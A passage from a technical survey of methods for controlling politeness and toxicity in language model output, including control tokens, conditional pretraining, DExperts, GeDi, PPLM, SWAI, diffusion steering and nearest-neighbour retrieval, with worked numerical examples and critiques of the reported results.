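It takes more than two labels to distinguish polite, mildly rude and vicious sentences. *Quark* (2022) adds K reward tokens to the vocabulary of an already trained model such as GPT-2, then trains it further with one of these tokens in front of each prompt. With five levels, for example, the lowest token could label vicious continuations, the middle token curt ones and the highest token courteous ones. To reduce toxicity, the developer then generates text with the highest token in front of the prompt.

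SteerLM, a 2023 method for training assistants, labels each training response with a list of attribute values. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes how developers train an attribute prediction model on human ratings, use it to rate a collection of prompts and responses, and finetune the main model (train it further) to write each response given its ratings. When using the model, a developer might request helpfulness 4 and humour 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer* applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using nine attributes and a 13-billion-parameter version as the attribute prediction model.

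Giving the model an attribute value doesn't guarantee that its output will match. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM never checks its own responses against the requested values during training. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses and trains the model towards the distribution p(x | c, a), derived from the attribute model's estimates using Bayes' rule. Fluency can also suffer. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version used different training data and a different procedure from the original, so the result may not apply to SteerLM in general.

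*LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) controls 40 numerical properties of a text, such as sentence length and the number of sophisticated words, but not politeness or toxicity. A small network combines the requested values into one vector and adds it to the input vector of the token that starts every text. All later tokens can attend to that token, so the requested values can affect the whole text.

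A user will rarely want to set all 40 values. Elgaar and Amiri therefore hide a random share ρ of the values from each training example, drawn from this distribution with b = 5:

p(ρ) = b / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) · 1 / (1 + ρ)ᵇ⁺¹, for ρ between 0 and 1

About 75% of examples then have less than 30% of their values hidden, and about 10% have more than half hidden. The model trains mostly on nearly complete lists but also learns to work with only a few values.

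The LingGen evaluation scaled every property to a standard deviation of 1 and measured the squared difference between requested and actual values. LingGen's average error was 1.08. Its base model scored 2.00 without control, which is the expected difference between two unrelated texts on this scale. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from 2024 that received the targets in a prompt, did worse than the uncontrolled base model, at 3.11. LingGen took no longer per token than its base model. Numerical control of politeness would probably be less precise, because a program can calculate LingGen's properties exactly, while politeness scores come from people or classifiers that disagree.

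### Conditional pretraining with good and bad sentences

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test of toxicity labels. The researchers used the labels in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of general text. Their models were small even for the time. They had the same 124-million-parameter design as the smallest GPT-2 and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection.

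The researchers split each document into sentences and scored every sentence with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on Civil Comments. Sentences on the clean side of a 0.00056 threshold got a "good" token and all others a "bad" token, except for a random 1% that got no label. If this is a toxicity score between 0 and 1, the threshold is very strict, and the bad group probably included many sentences that few people would find toxic. Labeling each sentence worked much better than labeling each document.

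To generate text, the researchers started with the good token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero from then on. Otherwise, the model could produce a bad token and continue in that style, because the two labels often alternate in the training data.

They compared conditional training with standard pretraining and four other objectives:

| Objective | Treatment of a toxic sentence |
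|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | The model learns to predict it like any other sentence. |
| Filtering | Developers remove the whole document if its average score is too toxic. |
| Conditional training | The model learns to predict it after the bad token. |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to give its tokens lower probabilities. |
| Reward-weighted regression | The sentence counts for less in training. |
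| Advantage-weighted regression | The sentence counts for less if its score is worse than the model predicted. |

Each model generated 4,096 texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Both scores are small because most unprompted text is harmless. Detoxify produced both the training labels and these scores, so the comparison can't distinguish a real fall in toxicity from a better fit to quirks in Detoxify's scoring.

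Filtering came second. The two regression methods improved only slightly on standard pretraining. For reward-weighted regression, this may be because toxic sentences still carried substantial weight in training. The method multiplies a sentence's contribution by exp(R/β), where the reward R is minus the toxicity score and β was 1, so a sentence with the maximum toxicity of 1 still counted e⁻¹, or 37%, as much as one with a toxicity of 0.

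Conditional training mostly preserved general ability. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the conditional model was slightly more accurate than the standard one, while the other objectives lowered accuracy. Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity a great deal but left the model with very low accuracy. On GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, conditional training came closest to standard pretraining. It also had the best combination of low toxicity and predictions close to those of GPT-3, a much larger model. The conditional model's texts were somewhat less varied than the standard model's. In a separate experiment on the style of Python code, the conditional model solved fewer programming problems than the standard one.

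Korbak and colleagues then tested whether labels work as well when introduced later in training. They took standard models after 50% or 90% of training and used labels only for the remainder. Both models ended up more toxic than the one trained with labels throughout, and the model that started at 90% was the more toxic of the two. Even that model had labels for 10% of training, whereas finetuning usually takes up less than 2%. Using labels from the start also led to less toxic replies to prompts written to provoke toxicity, although such prompts still raised toxicity.

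These results come from a very small model. A larger model has more capacity to learn what a label means, but it also has more text to learn from. Korbak and colleagues cite some evidence from a larger system, Google's PaLM 2, where adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results for toxicity.

### Why labelling toxic text can beat deleting it

Deleting toxic text is simpler than labelling it, and the Korbak experiment shows that deletion can work well. But deletion also removes whatever else the text contained. A filter may reject a document about a political dispute because of its quotations, and the model then can't learn from the facts and vocabulary around them.

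Deleting toxic text also leaves the model unprepared for toxic input. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) point out that a toxic prompt is unlike anything in a filtered training set, so the model may still give an offensive answer, and that filtering makes no use of the negative examples. If sentences are labelled instead, the model trains on many documents in which a good sentence follows a bad one. It can learn from these how to reply decently to an insult, and it can learn the difference between the two labels from sentences on the same topic.

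*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, although it concerns harmful requests in general. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model went along with. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered web text and rose to 43.8% when they kept only the text with the best safety score. They attribute the rise to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe text. Rewriting moderately unsafe text with explanations of its risks lowered the rate to 33.6%.

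A model trained with labels can still write toxic text, and anyone who can put the token for toxic text in front of a prompt can ask for it. This drawback matters most for models whose weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the input.

### Web addresses and harmfulness tags

Web text already comes with one kind of label, the address of its site. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that puts this address in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining and uses plain documents for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo did as well on ten standard tasks as an ordinary model trained on 50% more data.

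The addresses can also control style. The researchers generated 4,096 texts with English Wikipedia's address in the input and scored them with Detoxify, as Korbak and colleagues had done. With the address, the MeCo model's text was several-fold less toxic than text a standard model generated without it. The address also reduced toxicity in the standard model, which had never seen addresses used as labels, but not to the MeCo model's level. English Wikipedia supplied only about 0.26% of the training documents, so a label doesn't have to be common to be useful.

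This form of control needs no manual labelling, but it is as broad as CTRL's codes. Wikipedia's address steers the model toward text like Wikipedia's, and low toxicity is only one feature of such text. The address would suit a factual article better than a friendly email. Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string and found the same average performance on the ten tasks, so the benefit seems to come mainly from marking which documents belong together. Readable addresses still have an advantage for controlling a trained model, because a developer can invent new ones. A made-up address for a quiz site improved answers to general knowledge questions.

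Maini and colleagues insert a tag for potentially unsafe content at random positions in every unsafe training passage, at a rate of 5% of the passage's tokens. Safe text never contains the tag, so the model learns to predict it where a text is becoming unsafe. During generation, the system checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next and avoids wordings that make it likely, without ever supplying the tag itself.

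Their method for this, Safe Beam Search, modifies beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. At each step it discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability and then keeps the most probable of the rest. With invented numbers, two texts to keep and the prompt "The mayor gave a long speech and everyone", a step could look like this:

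| Next word | Probability | Chance that the tag comes next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheered | 0.30 | 0.01 | kept |
| hated | 0.25 | 0.12 | discarded |
| booed | 0.20 | 0.06 | discarded |
| left | 0.15 | 0.02 | kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "cheered" and "hated". The rule always discards half the candidates, even when all are harmless, so it can exclude good wording for no benefit.

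After safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared after further training on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. A model with tags in pretraining then had an attack success rate of about 8%, compared with about 30% for a standard model that saw tags only in finetuning. This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of early tags, because the first model also seems to have had safer pretraining data. The data changes alone, including examples of refusals and moral education, had already lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so the further drop to about 8% is a better estimate of what the tags and the modified search added.

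### Fixed attributes, faulty labels and missing labels

Developers have to choose the attributes before training. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) could compare its method with CTRL on only five of seven topics, because CTRL had no matching control codes for military topics or space. Castillo and colleagues call this problem "pre-committing", since adding an attribute can mean repeating the whole training process. They use hundreds of labels to avoid it, but estimate that labelling enough text for one pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Labelling with a single toxicity classifier takes far less computation.

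Finetuning can add control of an attribute after the original training. Schioppa and colleagues added control of politeness and length to a finished translation model in about a fifth of the original training time, with results similar to those of tags. But choosing between "Sie" and "du", the formal and informal German words for "you", is a small change. For toxicity, labels introduced late worked less well than early ones in both studies that compared the two.

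A model also learns the mistakes in its labels. Suppose 8% of sentences are toxic, and a classifier flags 90% of these but also 5% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 sentences, 118 get the bad label, and 46 of them are harmless. The other 882 get the good label, and 8 of them are toxic. A model that perfectly imitates the sentences labeled good would still write a toxic sentence about 0.9% of the time.

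Errors that affect one group more than others are worse, because they change what the model writes about. If the same classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences that mention gay people, 80% of these sentences get the good label, compared with 95% of other harmless sentences. In text generated with the good label, harmless mentions of gay people would then be about 16% rarer relative to other harmless text. Detoxify's training data, Civil Comments, has this kind of association between identity terms and toxicity. If the same classifier is used to score the output, the missing mentions would look like an improvement.

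A model trained only on labelled text performs poorly without labels. When Gao and colleagues put an address in front of every training document, the model averaged 50.3% on the ten tasks when tested without addresses, compared with 55.7% for a standard model. Ending the training with plain documents raised the average to 56.7%. Other developers leave out some labels throughout training. Korbak and colleagues did so for 1% of sentences, and Schioppa and colleagues hid each attribute 20% of the time. These measures teach the model to handle an unlabelled prompt, but it then infers the style from the context, as an ordinary model does, so a developer who wants dependable control still has to attach the label to every prompt.

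## Reweighting the next word while the text is being written

Developers can also leave the base model exactly as it is and change its next-token probabilities each time it is about to pick a token. The starting point is the token-by-token form of Bayes' rule:

p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(a | c, x₁ … xₜ)

The base model supplies the first factor. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the second, the chance that the finished text will have the attribute.

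### A worked step and the control strength

The easiest estimate to follow by hand uses two extra language models, one finetuned on polite text and one on impolite text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, call these the expert and the anti-expert and combine them with the base model like this:

p(v) ∝ p_base(v) · (p_polite(v) / p_impolite(v))^α

The same update in terms of logits is z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z⁺ comes from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. The exponent α is the control strength. Suppose the text so far is "I think your second figure is" and only three tokens can follow. With invented numbers:

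| Next token | Base model | Polite model | Impolite model | Polite / impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rubbish | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 |
| mistaken | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.00 |

At α = 1, multiplying each base probability by its ratio gives 0.083, 0.400 and 1.000. These add up to 1.483, and dividing by that total gives the controlled probabilities. Other values of α raise the ratio to a different power first:

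| α | rubbish | wrong | mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Setting α to 0 leaves the base model unchanged, and a negative α makes the text ruder using the same two models. "Wrong" is polite by its ratio, but its probability falls once α passes a certain point because "mistaken" has a higher ratio. As α grows, the probability of the token with the highest ratio approaches 1, however badly that token fits the sentence.

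Rare tokens make this worse. A fourth candidate, "Dear", might have a probability of 0.001 in the base model, 0.02 in the polite model and 0.0001 in the impolite one. Because its polite-to-impolite ratio is 200, it would get about 12% of the probability at α = 1 and about 88% at α = 2, even though "I think your second figure is Dear" makes no sense. Liu and colleagues therefore apply top-p sampling to the base model first and reweight only the tokens that remain.

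By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which a token changes the odds that the text is polite. The exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by the probability that the text is polite, not by the odds, so it changes the base probabilities less. If the text so far is equally likely to be polite or impolite, the three tokens have a 0.14, 0.57 and 0.83 chance of belonging to a polite text. Multiplying the base probabilities by these and rescaling gives 0.17, 0.42 and 0.41, compared with 0.06, 0.27 and 0.67 from the ratio.

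### Four estimates of the attribute

FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, uses a classifier to predict whether an unfinished text will have the desired attribute once it is complete. The classifier is trained on the openings of texts, each labelled with the attribute of the whole text, and it directly estimates the second factor in Bayes' rule. But it has to evaluate every candidate token separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that would take 50,000 evaluations per step, so a practical system scores only the base model's most probable tokens.

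Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get all these judgments from two runs of one small language model. They train it with control tokens, as in CTRL, then run it once with the token for the wanted attribute a and once with the token for its opposite, ā. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule converts the pair into an attribute estimate:

p(a | x₁ … xₜ) = p(a) · p(x₁ … xₜ | a) / [p(a) · p(x₁ … xₜ | a) + p(ā) · p(x₁ … xₜ | ā)]

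GeDi multiplies the base probabilities by this estimate raised to a power ω, the control strength, and also deletes many candidates with low estimates. It averages the evidence over the length of the text, which makes generation more reliable for texts of different lengths. With averaging, a single token changes the estimate only slightly, so ω has to be large. Liu and colleagues used 30 when they tested GeDi.

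Because GeDi's estimate cannot exceed 1, GeDi changes word probabilities less when the text so far clearly has the attribute. For example, if the odds are already 99 to 1 that the text is polite, and we ignore the averaging, the estimate would be 0.94 for "rubbish" and 0.998 for "mistaken", so the rude word would lose little probability at a low ω. DExperts would apply the ratios 0.17 and 5 however polite the text already was.

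An advantage of GeDi and DExperts is that whatever the two sides of the comparison have in common cancels out. Krause and colleagues trained a model on positive and negative film reviews and used it to continue the openings of book chapters. When the model wrote positive text directly, raters thought that 55% to 61% of its continuations resembled film reviews. When the same model only guided GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figure was 2%, and the text was about as book-like as GPT-2 XL's own. Both sides of the comparison gave words such as "cinematic" a high probability, so the ratio did not make those words more likely.

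PPLM, the method of *Plug and Play Language Models*, works inside the base model. A transformer, the usual design for language models, stores numbers for each earlier token and consults them when it predicts the next one. PPLM changes these stored numbers, H, in four steps:

1. A small classifier estimates from the model's activations how likely the text is to have the attribute.
2. The system calculates the gradient of that estimate, which is the direction of change in H that would raise it fastest, and moves H a little in that direction.
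3. It repeats the first two steps, between 3 and 10 times in all.
4. It recalculates the next-token probabilities from the changed H and samples a token.

With ΔH for the total change, η for the step size and γ for a scaling constant, each update is:

ΔH ← ΔH + η · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Without constraints, this procedure soon produces nonsense that scores well on the classifier. PPLM limits this by penalizing shifts in the next-token distribution away from the base model's, and by sampling from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the changed one.

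PPLM's classifier can be very small, with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, or even just a list of words. Its gradient updates did not always do better than drawing several samples and keeping the one the classifier scored highest. In a test of positive and negative sentiment, human raters found the requested sentiment in 19.3% of GPT-2's unmodified texts, 41.5% of texts selected this way, and 39.6% of texts written with the updates alone, which were also less fluent. Using both methods raised the figure to 73.7%. For topics, selection alone reached only 15.8% and updates alone 46.9%. Selection works only when the base model often produces the attribute anyway, as it does with negative text.

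### What the methods need and how they compare

| Method | What developers train | What they need from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | a one-layer classifier, or nothing if they use a word list | activations and gradients |
| FUDGE | a classifier of partial texts | next-token probabilities |
| GeDi | one language model with control tokens | next-token probabilities and the same vocabulary |
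| DExperts | two language models | next-token probabilities and the same vocabulary |

The extra models can be much smaller than the base model, but they have to divide text into the same tokens because the method combines scores token by token. A developer who switches to a base model with a different vocabulary must retrain them. The method can also work with partial access to the probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered the smallest GPT-3 model through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens, and lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

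They also compared three of the methods on GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The expert and anti-expert came from Civil Comments. The anti-expert trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no rater had marked, so the disputed comments in between played no part. The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it is so slow) and 25 continuations of each:

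| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small models | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large models | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

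DExperts cut toxicity probability by about three quarters and took two to four times as long as the base model. PPLM took 270 times as long, with almost no benefit. The original PPLM paper reported mixed results on ordinary prompts. Toxic continuations fell from 10% to 6% for the prompt "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". It found a much larger effect on prompts optimised to provoke racist text.

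GeDi's perplexity of 60 in Liu and colleagues' test seems poor compared with Krause and colleagues' results, in which raters scored the linguistic quality of its text at least as high as that of GPT-2 XL's. The two tests used different base models, prompts and ways of choosing tokens. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, while Liu and colleagues sampled.

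Most of the effect of DExperts comes from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. When the non-toxic expert generated the continuations alone, expected maximum toxicity fell only to 0.485, and perplexity rose to 40.6. The expert had learned the style of news comments, and subtracting the anti-expert removes much of that style because both models share it. DExperts matched GeDi with only about 650 comments for the anti-expert, a similarly small set for the expert, and roughly three minutes of training on one graphics processor.

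Human raters saw a smaller difference than the table suggests. When they compared one continuation from each model, they judged DExperts less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. Most continuations of a non-toxic prompt are harmless with or without control, but the table's measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations.

A hostile context is harder to overcome. Liu and colleagues ran a sentiment test on prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations had been negative. DExperts made 36% of the continuations positive, but only 4% when it used the anti-expert without the expert. Steering away from one attribute value therefore doesn't reliably produce its opposite. This matters for politeness, because text that isn't rude isn't necessarily polite. They also tried rewriting, using a base model that reproduces the sentence it is given. "Great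 food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant", which has the requested sentiment but omits the complaint.

### SWAI: word counts in place of extra models

SWAI, the 2026 method of An and colleagues, replaces the extra models with a table of token scores. To build the table for "polite", a program counts how often each token v occurs in polite text, c(v), and in all other text, c′(v). With N and N′ for the total numbers of tokens, the score is a difference of log-odds:

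s(v) = log [(c(v) + αᵥ) / (N + α₀ − c(v) − αᵥ)] − log [(c′(v) + αᵥ) / (N′ + α₀ − c′(v) − αᵥ)]

The constants αᵥ smooth the counts so that a token missing from one side doesn't produce an infinite score. Each is 1% of the token's total count (or 0.01 if the token never occurs), and α₀ is their sum. These constants have nothing to do with the control strength α in DExperts. SWAI then divides the score by its estimated standard error:

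z(v) = s(v) / √(1 / (c(v) + αᵥ) + 1 / (c′(v) + αᵥ))

Take an invented corpus with 30,000 tokens of polite text, 60,000 tokens of other text and an α₀ of 900:

| Token | Count in polite text | Count elsewhere | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 90 | 30 | 1.75 | 8.5 |
| Splendid | 3 | 0 | 5.29 | 0.9 |

"Splendid" has higher log-odds than "Thanks" because it never occurs outside polite text. But it occurs only three times, which is weak evidence, so dividing the log-odds by their standard error puts "Thanks" far ahead.

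At each step of generation, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest z. This multiplies their probabilities by e^1.5, or about 4.5, before rescaling. If "mistaken" were the only boosted token in the earlier example, its probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.53. Strongly and faintly polite tokens get the same boost, so z determines only which tokens receive it. Looking up z in the table takes almost no computation. Restricting the boost to likely tokens protects fluency, as top-p does for DExperts.

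A rule that always boosts 50 tokens also boosts some that are unrelated to the attribute. In the politeness test, 28% to 36% of the boosted tokens scored zero because they were missing from the table, and another 1% to 2% had negative scores.

The table makes the corpus's associations easy to inspect. The highest-scoring words for polite text are "Thanks", "help", "for" and "please", and for impolite text they are "why" and "Why". The neutral list begins with an opening angle bracket and "url", which are pieces of the corpus's placeholder for web addresses. For toxic text, "you" scores highest, ahead of every swear word, and "black", "woman" and "women" are all in the top 50, so a request for toxic text also pushes the model toward these words. The non-toxic list ranks "government", "million" and "season" highly, so a request for non-toxic text also nudges the model toward news reports.

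An and colleagues tested SWAI on the Wikipedia part of the Stanford Politeness Corpus. The models had to rewrite requests as polite, neutral or impolite, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results:

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 56.7% | 18.6 | 49.5% | 38.8 |
| GeDi | 22.1% | 52.0 | 15.6% | 64.7 |
| DExperts | 68.8% | 15.6 | 71.4% | 21.7 |
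| SWAI | 77.2% | 25.9 | 79.2% | 31.9 |

SWAI was the most accurate method on both models, but its text was less fluent, as measured by perplexity, than DExperts' text on both models and prompting's on the larger one. SWAI's accuracy depends on the scores in the table. Shuffling them among the tokens lowered accuracy for each class by 25 to 36 points, and using the opposite class's scores lowered it by about 50 points.

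The comparison with prompting is not a fair test of current practice, because both Llama models were base versions without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to carry out requests. A base model may treat "Rewrite the following text to be polite" as the opening of a document to continue. SWAI's reweighting doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, so using base models handicaps prompting much more than SWAI.

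The comparison with the other methods is also uncertain. GeDi did worse than random guessing among three equally common classes, which suggests a problem with how it was set up for this task. The published accuracies are consistent with samples of 250 texts for SWAI, 97 for prompting and only 77 each for GeDi and DExperts. With 77 texts, the margin of error on DExperts' 68.8% is about 10 points either way, so SWAI's 8-point lead over DExperts on the larger model could be due to chance. SWAI's 20-point lead over prompting is too large for chance to explain.

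The toxicity test needs even more care, because it counts toxic text as a success when the request was for toxic text. Recall here is the share of those requests that produced it, and precision is the share of toxic outputs that were meant to be toxic:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50.3% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 0.010 |
| GeDi | 52.6% | 54.9% | 52.6% | 0.461 |
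| DExperts | 76.9% | 72.2% | 58.3% | 0.585 |
| SWAI | 78.3% | 97.6% | 38.5% | 0.552 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Prompting failed only at producing toxic text on request, which few developers would consider a fault. The test therefore gives no evidence that SWAI is better than prompting at avoiding toxic text.

The rows also seem to describe different tests. Prompting's figures imply that half of its requests were for toxic text, while SWAI's imply 104 out of 300. A system that never wrote anything toxic would have 50% accuracy on the first test and 65% on the second. DExperts' F1 is too low to follow from its precision and recall if both describe the toxic class, so its figures are probably averages over the two classes, while SWAI's describe the toxic class alone. SWAI has slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower F1 than DExperts, but these differences are weak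 evidence about which method is better.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model of the kind that *DLM-SWAI* (2026) steers starts with a block of masked positions and fills them in over many steps. At each step it predicts every masked position, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and leaves the rest for later. *DLM-SWAI* uses the same kind of score table as SWAI but adds a different bias to each token's logit:

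bias(v) = λ · clip(z(v), −8, 8)

Here "clip" limits the score to between −8 and 8, and λ is the control strength. Tokens with negative scores now lose probability, and strongly polite tokens gain more than faintly polite ones. With the paper's λ of 0.7 for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, the bias can reach 5.6, compared with SWAI's fixed 1.5. The bias acts on all masked positions at once. It also changes the order in which the model fills them, because the model fills a position early when the bias makes a favoured token very probable there, and later predictions then depend on that token.

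Both models in this study were instruction-tuned, and the bias improved politeness over prompting by much less than SWAI did. LLaDA's accuracy rose from 63.2% with a prompt to 64.0% with the bias, a difference of less than two texts in a sample of 200. Dream's rose from 52.6% to 60.5%. Perplexity fell slightly for both. The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with the human labels on only 72% of the original requests, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The two studies used different kinds of models, but the result is consistent with SWAI's large lead coming partly from models that could not follow instructions.

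The bias was better at preventing toxicity than at producing it. Compared with prompting, it raised accuracy from 83.0% to 92.5% when the goal was non-toxic text, but lowered it from 30.0% to 15.4% when the goal was toxic text. The researchers attribute this drop to safety training in the underlying models. However, the non-toxic outputs had a higher average toxicity score from Perspective API with the bias (0.146) than with prompting (0.124).

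Increasing λ kept raising the measured politeness accuracy even after the text became incoherent. At λ = 2, a request for a polite version of a question about a video game produced repetitive text such as "for you please for for you". The researchers therefore chose the largest λ that still gave coherent text, rather than the one with the highest accuracy.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, use diffusion to plan a text before writing it. Their model, STAR-LDM, builds on GPT-2 Large. After reading the prompt, it starts from random noise and refines it in about 50 steps into a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the continuation. It then writes the continuation from left to right with this plan as an extra input. A small classifier can steer the plan while it is still forming. At each step the model follows this direction,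 where z is the unfinished plan and s the control strength:

∇ log p(z) + s · ∇ log p(a | z)

This is Bayes' rule again, after taking logarithms and gradients. Setting s = 1 recovers the exact rule, and a larger s gives the classifier more weight. The classifier trains on plans with different amounts of noise, so it can judge a plan at any stage.

Lovelace and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on Civil Comments and tested it with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Over a range of control strengths, STAR-LDM balanced low toxicity and low perplexity better than DExperts. Steering needs few resources once the model exists, but the model had to be trained on about 16 billion tokens, so this approach can't be added to an existing model as DExperts can. It may also suit toxicity better than formality, because the embeddings mostly capture meaning rather than surface wording, and two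 sentences with the same meaning can differ in formality through wording alone.

### When inverting a classifier fails

PPLM and STAR-LDM both follow a classifier's gradient, but they also have a term that keeps the output close to what the language model would normally produce. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, removed that safeguard to see what the classifier contributes alone. They used concept-bottleneck models, in which a short list of numbers, the concept code, carries the requested attributes to the text generator. During training, an encoder computes the code from a real text, and classifiers are trained to predict the attributes from the code. When generating new text, the system has no text to encode, so it must find a suitable code another way.

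The obvious method is classifier inversion, which starts with a rough code and adjusts it until classifiers predict the requested attributes. Bing and Shao tried this on restaurant reviews, using 50 adjustment steps and four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Inversion scored between 41.5% and 46.9% accuracy on four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while random guessing would average about 42.5%. The text was either repetitive or off topic, and a language model judge found no fluent review among 20 samples.

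The inverted codes failed because they were unlike any in the generator's training data. On a distance scale adjusted for the normal spread of the codes, they lay 3 to 7 times farther from the training data than codes that worked. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they disturbed the generator's activations about 40 times as strongly as a code from a real text did. None of the system's own figures revealed the failure, since the training measures looked healthy and the classifiers rated the inverted codes as excellent matches for the request.

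Two repairs support this explanation. Adding a penalty for codes far from the training data raised accuracy to 57.4% on the smallest GPT-2 and 52.8% on the Llama model, and cut perplexity from about 130 to about 20. A better repair replaced inversion with a small network that learned the average code of the training texts with each combination of attributes, and the system used that average. On combinations from the training data, accuracy reached 67.7% on GPT-2 and 81.7% on Llama.

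The experiments did not cover politeness, formality or toxicity, and the result doesn't carry over directly to methods that have a fluency term, though those methods can also fail. Bing and Shao quote earlier results from the same benchmark in which PPLM scored 42.5% and FUDGE 41.7% when controlling all four attributes at once, no better than guessing. Those scores came from separate classifiers applied to the finished text, whereas the classifiers that guided the inversion indicated success throughout.

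## Retrieving examples in the wanted style

A system can also use stored text to control style. At each step, it searches a datastore for contexts similar to the current one and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. Developers can change the style by changing the datastore, without training another language model.

### How a nearest-neighbour language model works

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, designed the method to improve next-word prediction in general. They point out that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" call for the same next words. A language model can give the two contexts similar internal vectors even if it doesn't know those words, so looking up what followed similar contexts can help. The method has four steps:

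1. The base model reads a text collection once. For every token, the system stores the vector that the model computed from the preceding context, paired with the token itself.
2. During generation, the model computes the same kind of vector for the text so far, and the system finds the k closest stored vectors.
3. The system turns the distances into probabilities, so that closer neighbours count for more.
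4. It mixes these probabilities with the base model's.

If dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, the last two steps are:

p_kNN(v) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ / T), summed over the neighbours whose stored token is v

p(v) = λ · p_kNN(v) + (1 − λ) · p_base(v)

The weight λ sets how much the neighbours count. T is a temperature added in later versions, and T = 1 gives the original formula.

Suppose the text so far is "You fixed the link," and the search returns three neighbours:

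| Stored context | Next token | Distance | exp(−d) at T = 1 | exp(−d/10) at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You found the source, | thanks | 1 | 0.368 | 0.905 |
| You moved the page back, | thanks | 2 | 0.135 | 0.819 |
| You changed it again, | whatever | 3 | 0.050 | 0.741 |

At T = 1, the probability of "thanks" is (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.553, or 0.91. At T = 10 it is 0.70, because a high temperature makes the neighbours count almost equally and two of the three have "thanks". If the base model gives "thanks" a probability of 0.2, mixing in the 0.91 with λ = 0.8 produces 0.8 · 0.91 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.77, while λ = 0.25 produces 0.38.

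Because the formula adds probabilities, it can make a word likely much more easily than it can rule one out. A rude word with a base probability of 0.5 still has a probability of at least 0.1 at λ = 0.8, even if no neighbour contains it.

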